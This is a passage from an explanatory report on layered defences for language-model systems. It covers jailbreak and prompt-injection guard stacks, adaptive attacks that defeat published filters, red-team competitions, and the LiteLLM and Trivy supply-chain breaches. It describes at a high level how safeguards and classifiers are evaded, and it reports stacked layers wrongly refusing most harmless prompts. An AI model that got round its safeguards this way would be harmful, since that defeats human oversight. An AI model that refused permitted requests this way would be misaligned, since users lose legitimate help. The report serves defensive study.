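| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the success of the first attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers made no detectable difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then looked for shared vulnerability. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers repeated the attack on Vicuna with no layers, the successes of any two runs correlated at 0.62 on average, and no pair of layers exceeded that figure by more than the measurement uncertainty. Differences in difficulty between the requests accounted for 71% of the association between layers. The layers did not fail independently, but the experiment gave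 no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 attack prompts to measure how often the layers missed the same attacks. The guard blocked 786, the middle probe 30 and the anomaly filter 7. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so their failures correlated perfectly, but this is not evidence of a common blind spot because neither layer was doing anything. The researchers recommend always including the unprotected model in such comparisons so that inactive layers are easy to spot. They ran this part of the experiment only once.

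Finally, they attacked six assembled stacks. The prediction in the next table is the share of requests that got past every layer in the separate tests.

| Stack around Vicuna | Best single layer | Prediction | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
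| Middle probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer by about 7 percentage points, but testing the layers separately had suggested an improvement of 17 points. With all seven layers, too few attacks succeeded for the differences to mean much.

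Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the failed predictions to interactions between layers, but chance could explain much of the gap more simply. A request that fails against one layer by chance still counts as stopped. Even with no layers, two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests and correlate at 0.62 would both succeed on only 67%, which is close to the prediction for three of the pairs. Separate tests could therefore appear to show a benefit from combining two layers that do nothing. The separate results overstated the protection under either explanation.

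The pairs were also a weak test of defence in depth. None included the guard, and in three of the four neither layer reduced attack success on its own, so it is unsurprising that combining them did not help.

On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests with no added layers. The six-layer stack let through 6%, though the predicted rate was 1% and the best single layer let through 5%. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but the guard alone had already cut the success rate to about 1%.

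### A different attack changes the ranking

When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a different attack method, the success rate against the guard rose from 3% to 19%, barely below the 22% the new attack achieved against Vicuna alone. This happened even though the new attack tried only about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. The priming prompt, which had been useless against the first attack, reduced the second attack's success rate to 7%.

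This is a reason to keep more than one kind of layer. A company that tested only the first attack would have kept the guard and probably removed the priming prompt. But the results for the second attack cover one layer at a time, so they do not show whether the priming prompt would have made up for the guard's weakness when the layers were combined.

The study is a preprint, and both models are small and old. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable layers to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and stricter settings might have stopped more attacks. They do not claim that their results apply to the largest models or to prompt injection.

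The value of a layer can change considerably with a newer model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, a fixed set of attacks without added defences succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 6.9% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a reminder to the prompt reduced the rate by a third for GPT-4o-mini, to 39.3%, and by almost nine-tenths for GPT-5.4-mini, to 0.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell only from 50.4% to 45.0%.

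### Harmless requests that no single layer refuses

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the Vicuna stack 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. When the layers were tested separately, 60 of these prompts were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including the same 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

If the layers had refused prompts independently, the expected total would have been 81. The layers' separate results gave a total of only 60 because several layers refused the same prompts, but this advantage disappeared when the layers were assembled into a stack.

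This happens because two of the layers change what the model receives. The priming prompt adds an instruction, and the aggregator alters the user's text. A user might ask a harmless question about household chemicals. With the aggregator alone, the model might refuse one of the four altered copies and answer three, so the user gets an answer. With the priming prompt alone, the model might classify the original question as harmless and answer it. With both layers, the priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the questions it has to interpret are garbled. It might then refuse three of the four copies, and the aggregator would return a refusal.

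This example is invented, but Alotaibi and Ahmed give the same general explanation, and another of their results fits it. Without the guard, the stack still refused 82 prompts, although only 56 had failed in the separate tests, so the extra refusals do not depend on the guard. Chance in the attack cannot explain them either, because nobody was searching for prompts that the stack would refuse, and the result was the same in all three runs.

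On another set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the seven-layer stack refused 398, compared with the 90% predicted from the separate tests. Both sets contain prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. A threshold set on one kind of text can transfer badly to another. The middle probe blocked under 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the 100 matched prompts. Llama-2 refused half of those prompts without any added layers, so it could not provide a useful comparison.

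Interactions can also stop a component from working at all. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test of four defences for the stored memory of AI agents. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, a component that reorders search results could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. They warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

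### Combined defences against fixed attacks

Other researchers have found clear benefits from combining defences, especially when each defence is reasonably strong. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences and many of their combinations. They chose five representative attacks from a set of 19 and measured how much each defence reduced attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

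Among the guards that check a model's answers, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. Together they reduced it by 83.7%. Adding a third guard raised the reduction to 86.7%, and a fourth raised it to 87.6%. If the first two guards had missed attacks independently, the pair would have left roughly 10% of the original attack success (33.0% of 29.2%), but it left 16.3%. This suggests that their misses overlapped, though the comparison is approximate because the figures are averages over several attacks.

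The largest stack that Luo and Han recommend has six defences: two guards on the prompt, a reminder to the model and three guards on the answer. It reduced attack success by 97.4%. They then tested it and a small stack of two prompt guards on two newer models, using a mostly different set of harmful requests.

| Model and stack | Reduction in attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
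| GPT-5.4-mini, two guards | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, six defences | 100.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two guards | 84.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, six defences | 96.3% | 8.0% |

Without added defences, neither model refused any of the 250 harmless prompts. The larger stack stopped more attacks but also produced about six times as many false refusals.

But adding layers did not always raise false refusals by much. Luo and Han also tested a stack of four guards, without the reminder and one of the answer guards. It refused 8.0% of harmless prompts on GPT-5.4-mini and 7.2% on Gemini, close to the rates for all six defences. The reminder did not have the drastic effect that the priming prompt had in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, so engineers cannot assume that every layer that changes the prompt will interact badly with the others. Luo and Han chose the best defences for each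 stage before combining them, and they acknowledge that unexpected interactions could make another combination better.

Meta found a similar benefit for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines PromptGuard, a small classifier that looks for attacks in text, with AlignmentCheck, which uses a large model to look for signs that an attacker has diverted the agent from its goal. In a set of simulated tasks, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with neither layer and 1.75% with both, a lower rate than with either layer alone. With both layers, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, down from 47.7% with neither.

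### Adaptive attacks on published defences

The results from Luo and Han and from LlamaFirewall share a weakness, because nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

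Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced. On a subset of these tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

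One of the filters was PromptGuard, which is in all three of the stacks Luo and Han recommend and is half of the LlamaFirewall combination. It might therefore contribute much less to those stacks against an attacker who adapts.

Google found the same general problem, though its results were less dramatic. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of eight defences against three kinds of attack. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack was at least as successful as the unadapted one. In the other eight, the unadapted attack did better, possibly because the defence disrupted the automated search for attacks without fixing the vulnerability. Evaluators therefore need to test both adapted and unadapted attacks.

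Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and for some filters the attackers could see the filter's confidence score. The results show that the defences could be broken, but not how hard this would be for a typical attacker. They also tested each defence separately. Defeating every layer in isolation does not prove that an attacker can defeat them together, unless the attacker can also work through the stack one stage at a time. However, Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, and they conclude that simply adding more detectors does not solve the underlying problem. They still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

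### Whole stacks against adaptive attackers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most extensive tests of complete systems. It describes four sets of safeguards around Claude models. Human testers looked for jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

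| Safeguards | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers that read both | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

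The first improvement made the system both simpler and stronger by replacing two classifiers, each of which checked only part of an exchange, with one that checked the question and answer together. Some answers look harmless without the question, so the single classifier could catch attacks that got past the previous two. Testers found vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate, and the system refused less real traffic.

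The final system shows the benefit of combining different kinds of layers. Cunningham and colleagues tested several combinations on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone, and also more than a pair of separate classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. Yang similarly found that a rule layer and an LLM judge overlapped less than two judges.

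Anthropic's probe was much more useful than the probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. It uses activity from the whole network and keeps checking while the model writes its answer. For suspicious exchanges, the system averages the scores of the probe and the classifier instead of letting either one block the exchange alone. One can then outweigh a false alarm from the other, which helps explain how a two-part system can refuse only 0.05% of real traffic.

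The evidence for the final improvement is thin, however. At the previous system's rate, testers could expect to find one or two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. The protected models, the questions and the rewards for testers also changed between some rounds, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. No tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the required detail. The same was true of the previous system in the main test programme, but expert testers outside that programme did find such jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

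Researchers from Microsoft and other institutions tested a combined defence in a public competition, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences they faced and made 461,640 submissions. Some faced one of four defences (markings around untrusted text, a text classifier, an LLM judge or a probe), while others had to get past all four at once.

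Abdelnabi and colleagues found that combining the defences significantly reduced the attackers' success. This is stronger evidence for layers than a test with fixed attacks, because participants could design their emails to beat the whole combination. But the four defences were not equally effective. The LLM judge detected 99.4% of attacks, compared with 60% to 68% for text classifiers, and getting past it took five to six times as many attempts, so it may account for much of the combination's advantage. The competition used two older models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini.

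In the competition, layers had a benefit that their miss rates do not measure. Emails that the defences detected had made the assistant send the message far more often than emails that escaped detection. One likely reason is that an instruction disguised well enough to fool a detector is also harder for the assistant to follow. Cunningham and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they applied two methods of evading Anthropic's older classifiers to a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. A layer can therefore make an attack less useful even when the attacker gets past it, although the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could look for methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

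## How a security layer can add risk of its own

A control can make a system less secure, because it is also a program with its own permissions and errors, and an attacker may be able to get in through it. The formulas for joint miss rates leave out this risk. In those formulas, a filter that misses every attack leaves the stack as strong as it was without the filter.

This danger grows with the number of layers. Suppose that attackers have a probability c of taking over any one layer in a year, that the takeovers are independent, and that a single takeover is enough to cause the harm. For n layers, the probability of at least one takeover is then:

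1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

This formula has the same form as the one for false alarms. If c is 1%, the result is 1% for one layer, 3% for three and 9.6% for ten. The formula applies only to layers whose takeover would be enough to cause the harm, so the result depends heavily on each layer's permissions.

A security layer can add risk even when its code has no errors. *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems* (Wolff, 2016) examines how added defences can make a system less secure, including through their interactions with one another and with the people who use them.

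### A compromised scanner

Security tools often run in places that would be useful to an intruder. Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their *pipelines*, the automated processes that build, test and publish new versions. A pipeline usually holds credentials, such as the token for publishing releases, and a program running in the pipeline may be able to read them.

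In late February 2026, attackers exploited a configuration error in Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory from Trivy's maintainers, explains that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones.

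The main attack began on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC. The attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and altered two components that projects use to run the scanner on the code-hosting site GitHub. Projects usually request these components by a version tag, which is a label (such as 0.34.2) that points to one copy of the code. Anyone with enough access can move a tag. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags of one component and all seven tags of the other, so a pipeline that had used the same version number for months could receive malicious code.

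In the altered components, that code ran before the real scan. It copied secrets from the build machine's memory, searched more than 50 file locations for keys and passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to the attacker. Trivy's maintainers removed the malicious scanner after about three hours, one altered component after about four hours and the other after about twelve. On 22 March the attacker used separate stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions, which were available for about ten hours.

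LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. It is an open-source *gateway*, software that a company's applications use to reach language models from many providers, and it usually holds the company's access keys for all of them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and then another, 1.82.8. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker appears to have bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded the files directly.

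The second version was more dangerous because it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself until one developer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, which helped to expose the attack.

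### How certain the account is

The account of the attack on Trivy comes from its maintainers, who have little reason to exaggerate. The connection to LiteLLM is less certain. In March, while still investigating, LiteLLM wrote that it believed the attack on it had originated in the Trivy scan in its pipeline. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), dated 27 March, lists both projects as part of one campaign, along with tools from Checkmarx, another security company. However, it attributes the findings to security researchers and presents no investigation of its own.

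Some details come only from security firms. Snyk reports that LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, and that the malware stole the token for publishing on PyPI. Snyk names GitHub Actions as the pipeline service involved, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) refers to CircleCI.

Sources also disagree on how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean they were available for about three hours. LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package before 16:00.

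Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another security firm, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. A company's domain in the archive suggests that some of its data leaked, but does not establish that anyone broke into its systems.

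The attackers probably chose their targets deliberately. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said they had recently gone after security-related tools, which tend to run where valuable credentials are kept. A scanner needs to read the code it checks, but it doesn't need the token that publishes the finished package. If Snyk is right about the theft, LiteLLM's scanner had access to that token and so could have published the package itself.

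The case shows that running a scanner can lead to the loss of every secret it can access. It does not show that running one does more harm than good overall. Trivy's scans have presumably led developers to fix many vulnerabilities, and break-ins prevented this way go unreported.

### Controls that read hostile input

Filters and log-in checks are part of the attack surface because they read whatever a stranger sends. An error in the code that reads this input can give the stranger a way in.

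In a security notice, LiteLLM (2026) reports such an error in its check of access keys, which made versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 vulnerable to SQL injection. In this attack, someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data, and the program passes them to the database, which runs them. The error is especially serious in a key check because the check has to process requests from senders it has not yet identified.

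The same notices describe two ways to bypass the gateway's log-in checks. The first affected only deployments that had turned on a log-in method that is off by default, and LiteLLM's own cloud service was not exposed. The second required three specific conditions, and LiteLLM says it affected no cloud customers.

A flaw in LiteLLM's guardrails was closer to the machine learning part of the system. Administrators can write their own guardrails as short Python programs, and the gateway has a URL for testing them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) describes how the test feature ran this code in a home-made *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine. The code could escape and run with all the gateway's permissions. In the default Docker image, the packaged copy of LiteLLM that many companies install, the gateway ran as root, the account with full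 control.

By default, only someone with an administrator's credential could use the test feature. But Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of three flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code on the machine. The attacker could then reach the gateway's master key, its database password and the keys for every model provider the company had configured. Without a gateway, an intruder might have had to steal the provider keys from several applications.

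Attackers have tried to exploit the feature. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester* (2026) reports 569 requests to decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May. Each request guessed a master key and carried Python code, which ranged from a harmless probe to a complete attempt to escape the sandbox. Because the servers were decoys, the count doesn't show how often attacks on real gateways succeeded.

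These attacks exploited ordinary software errors in the code around the models, rather than tricking the models themselves. If an attacker words a prompt so that a guard model classifies it as harmless, as Nasr and colleagues did with several filters, the system is no worse off than it would be without a guard. But it may be much worse off if the attacker takes over the software that runs the guard. When the guard can only return "allow" or "block" and runs on a machine that holds no other secrets, an attacker who takes it over has little to gain beyond wrong verdicts.

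### A new control that weakens an old one

A control can also do harm by replacing existing protection, even if nobody attacks the control itself. Products that inspect encrypted web traffic are the best-measured example.

When a browser opens a secure web page, it checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site, and the two agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The encryption prevents anyone in between from reading the traffic, including security products that search for malware. Some antivirus programs and corporate network devices therefore *intercept* the connection. The product presents itself to the browser as the website, decrypts and inspects the traffic, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The browser can then check only its connection to the product. The traffic's safety on the open internet depends on how well the product checks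 certificates and chooses encryption, and browser makers have generally put far more work into both than the makers of these products.

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on nearly eight billion connections. Each browser sets up encryption in a recognisable way. If a connection was labelled as coming from Firefox, for example, but was set up differently, the researchers inferred that a product had intercepted it. They then compared the security of the intercepted connection with what the browser alone would have provided. The last column below shows their two figures multiplied together.

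| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure | All connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare, a large content network (US traffic) | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

The network devices that companies had bought to protect their staff did particularly badly. They made 62% of the connections that passed through them less secure, and 58% of those connections had severe vulnerabilities that could let an attacker intercept them later.

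The study did not measure how much malware the products stopped, and a company might reasonably accept slightly weaker encryption in exchange for catching many infected downloads. The severe vulnerabilities are harder to defend, because they came from poor engineering and inspection did not require them. The data are also almost a decade old, so the percentages should not be applied to current products.

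Controls can also interfere with each other in less obvious ways. Safeguards that alter a prompt can together cause refusals that none would cause alone, as happened in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. Interactions can also expose secrets. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that some custom guardrails returned a complete copy of the request they had checked, and the gateway logged whatever the guardrail returned. The copy could include the user's access key in readable form, visible to administrators with access to the spending logs and to anyone with access to the company's monitoring system. Checking requests and logging the guardrail's decisions are both sensible, and someone reviewing only one of them could easily have missed the leak.

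### Reliance on other layers

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asks whether hiring more guards makes nuclear sites safer, and describes three ways it can make the sites less safe.

The first is a *common-mode error*, in which one failure defeats several safeguards or a safeguard itself causes the disaster. Each additional guard is another person who might help a thief and who may know how to defeat the other guards. The formula at the start of this section applies here, with c as the probability that any one guard is disloyal. Equipment can fail in the same way. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

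*Social shirking* is the tendency of people to do less when they believe somebody else will do the job. Two guards watching the same door may each pay less attention than one guard would alone. Similarly, a programmer could be less careful knowing that a scanner will check the code, as could a reviewer knowing that a guard model has already approved a request.

The third is *overcompensation*. An organisation that believes it has become safer may take more risks, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Managers in the space shuttle programme had accepted signs of damage to the seals in the booster rockets, partly because each joint had a second seal. Both seals in one joint failed when Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning in 1986, and the shuttle was lost.

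Sagan explains how redundancy can fail, but his examples cannot show how often it does, because he selected cases in which something went wrong. Experiments give some support for the second mechanism. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) gave people, working alone or in pairs, simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report, and as likely to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about this tendency reduced how often they wrongly followed the aid, but not how often they missed problems it had failed to report. A second human reviewer may therefore add little if both reviewers rely on the same automated verdict.

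Frequent warnings cause a related problem, because people stop reading them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users of two browsers responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Google Chrome users ignored 70.2% of warnings about encrypted connections. Most such warnings come from badly configured websites rather than attacks, so users have probably learned to expect a false alarm. But Firefox users ignored only a third of that browser's encryption warnings and a tenth of its malware and phishing warnings. How people respond depends on the warning's design and on what they have learned to expect from it.

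This affects any layer that sends difficult cases to a person. GPT-5.5's low miss rate in Yang's tests depended on somebody stopping every harmful action it sent for review. If tired reviewers approved half of those actions, the miss rate would rise from 1.4% to about 5.6%. Adding another layer that raises many false alarms could raise the rate further, even if that layer detected attacks well, because the same reviewers would have more to read.

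### Would better isolation have prevented this?

Defenders of layering can reasonably reply that the scanner in the Trivy case was dangerous because it had too much access, which is a reason to apply least privilege rather than to drop the scanner. LiteLLM could have run the scan on a separate machine with no publishing token, and other layers would have helped as well.

*Pinning* means specifying exactly which copy of a program to install. A tag is a weak pin because somebody can move it to different code. A hash is a stronger pin because it is a long number calculated from the code itself, so it changes if anyone alters the code. According to the GitHub advisory, projects were safe if they had pinned Trivy's components to the hash of a safe recent copy. LiteLLM says that customers who used its official Docker image were also unaffected, because the image specified exact versions of its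 dependencies and did not rely on the malicious packages.

Short-lived credentials would probably have helped too. The last known malicious copy of Trivy disappeared at about 01:40 UTC on 23 March, and the first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared about 33 hours later. If the attacker stole a publishing token through Trivy, a token that expired after an hour would normally have been useless by then. But according to the advisory, copies of the malware may have remained in caches, and an attacker who expected tokens to expire could have used one immediately.

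Security layers such as pinning have weaknesses of their own. Pinning a component to a hash does not protect other components that it fetches by tag. Some projects had pinned one Trivy component to a hash from before April 2025. They received a safe copy of that component, but it then fetched the other Trivy component by its tag, which could deliver the malware.

Pinning also preserves old flaws. In March, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin the gateway to version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could confirm a later release. Version 1.82.6 did not contain the malware, but it had the SQL injection flaw in the key check, which LiteLLM fixed only in 1.83.7. The advice was reasonable at the time, but a company that followed it and then forgot about the pin would have remained exposed to the injection flaw.

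### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM's experience later in 2026 was a harder test of the reply. After the March attack, its chief executive and chief technology officer described plans to improve the release process, including pinned build tools, isolated environments and short-lived credentials (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). By October, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project also signed its Docker images, prevented anyone from moving their tags, and normally allowed releases only from an account tied to one laptop in its office.

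On 21 October, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the release. The signature was therefore genuine, but it confirmed only where the package came from, not that it was safe.

LiteLLM wrote that day that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that parts of its early account were wrong and published a fuller analysis. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the sequence:

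1. On 27 May, somebody accidentally published the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled that one.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the organisation's owner and had no restrictions, so it gave access to all of LiteLLM's code repositories.
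3. With that access, the attacker ran pipeline jobs that stole similar tokens from two engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the release, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The controls were not independent, so the product rule did not apply. The owner's token could be used to get both engineers' tokens, so a single break-in gave the attacker everything needed for a release that required two people. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock likewise depends on keeping the keys in separate places.

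Reliance on the other controls may also have played a part, but the evidence for this is weak. IT-Administrator reports that the team relaxed the laptop rule for convenience, so that engineers could deliver bug fixes every day. Nobody has reported that the other controls made the team feel safe doing so.

The October attack exposed a gap in the new layers, but it does not show that they were worthless. The project had protected its release pipeline but left an unrestricted owner's token on an experimental platform, and it had left the key to that platform valid for more than four months after publishing it. Cancelling that key or restricting that token could have closed the gap, but more checks on releases would not have. Pinning again protected companies that had specified an earlier version, because those versions were safe. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than two hours, although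 the security firm Wiz estimated that it had been downloaded about 49,000 times by then.

Isolation therefore works well for tools like Trivy, which can do their work without the access that made them dangerous. It works less well for controls that need their access. A product must decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, and a gateway needs a key to call a model provider. Engineers can limit the damage by not running the gateway as root or by removing software it doesn't need, but some exposure remains as long as the control does its job. Isolation helps even less with reliance, because even a filter with no permissions can lead a reviewer to read less carefully.

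## Reducing the models, software and permissions in a system

Engineers can isolate a component that has more access than it needs, or remove it if the system can do without it. Nobody can attack, misconfigure or forget to update a removed component, and reviewers have more time for the rest. This applies to the model, the software that runs it, and the tools and data it can use.

### A model that fits the task

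The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to match a model's *capacity* to the training data and the task. Capacity is how complicated a pattern the model can express, and it depends on the type of model and its number of adjustable values.

NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns against giving a model too much or too little capacity for its data. A model with too much may behave unreliably on the many kinds of input the data do not cover, and attackers can look for weaknesses there. A large model also has more room for hidden malware. A model with too little capacity handles unusual cases badly, which makes it easier to trick.

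NCSC published a revised edition in May 2024, according to DataGuidance (2024). The new edition, *Machine learning principles*, adds that excess capacity makes a model more likely to memorise its training data. It no longer states explicitly that too little capacity creates vulnerabilities, but NCSC still expects developers to understand the security problems of models that are too simple for their data.

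Both editions recommend trying classical, easily interpreted methods first and using a neural network only if the task justifies it. When people can follow a model's reasoning, they can notice odd behaviour, predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs and see where it needs outside controls. If a neural network is necessary, developers can *prune* it by removing unnecessary parts after training. NCSC cautions that pruning can reduce performance and that most of the work on it has been academic.

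Suppose the company with the support assistant wants to sort emails into refunds, deliveries, complaints and everything else. Either a large language model or a small classifier that counts words could do this. A misleading email might fool either one, but the classifier can only return one of four labels, so no email can make it write a reply or request a customer's record. Staff can also see which words led to each label. But if customers write in six languages and make many spelling mistakes, the classifier may be wrong too often to be useful.

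The NCSC offers this as practical advice and does not measure how much safer a smaller model is. The advice is better suited to developers who train their own models than to companies that rent one. A company choosing between language models cannot assume that an older or less capable one is safer. In the *AutoDojo* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the same fixed attacks far better than the older GPT-4o-mini.

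### Unused software

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much unnecessary software people deploy with their models. They studied *containers*, which package a program with the other software it needs. Many data scientists download a ready-made container, which may include code for training models even if they only want to run a trained one.

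The 15 containers in the study ran well-known language and image models on TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine learning frameworks. The researchers ran each container's task, recorded which files it opened and deleted the rest. The deleted files made up 36% to 80% of each container, and more than half in 13 of the 15. Several containers held a 1.55-gigabyte Nvidia library but mostly used one 155-kilobyte file in it.

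Zhang and colleagues checked that the smaller containers still worked by repeating three of the tasks: tuning a language model, training an image model and running a trained image model. Accuracy stayed the same in all three.

Removing the files eliminated 66% to 99% of each container's known vulnerabilities, meaning those that a scanner could match to a public catalogue. The benefit was much smaller for the most serious vulnerabilities. The table below adds up the results for all 15 containers, but it counts some vulnerabilities more than once because several containers came from the same download.

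| Severity | Before removal | After removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low | 4,620 | 875 | 81% |
| Negligible | 935 | 28 | 97% |
| All | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

Almost four-fifths of the critical vulnerabilities remained. This may be partly because the method keeps a whole file if the task uses any of it, so a flaw in an unused part of that file still counts as remaining.

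The largest reductions probably exaggerate the benefit. One of the two containers that lost 99% of their vulnerabilities started with 887, and 462 of those were in a single small package, linux-libc-dev. This package contains header files, which programmers need to compile software but which do not run, so deleting them probably did little to hinder an attacker.

Counts of known vulnerabilities could also understate the benefit of deleting unused code. Machine learning packages made up 53% to 97% of each container's size but had few reported vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that security researchers may not have examined these packages as thoroughly as ordinary software. If so, deleting unused machine learning code may remove flaws that nobody has found yet.

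Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, went further and removed unused code from inside the files. Their tool records which functions a task uses on the main processor (CPU) and which programs it starts on the graphics processor (GPU), then deletes most of the rest. Across ten tasks on four frameworks, it removed 46% to 72% of the CPU code and 66% to 75% of the GPU code. When PyTorch trained one small image model, 93% of its 616,000 CPU functions were unnecessary. The researchers repeated the tasks with the smaller files and found no difference in the final results.

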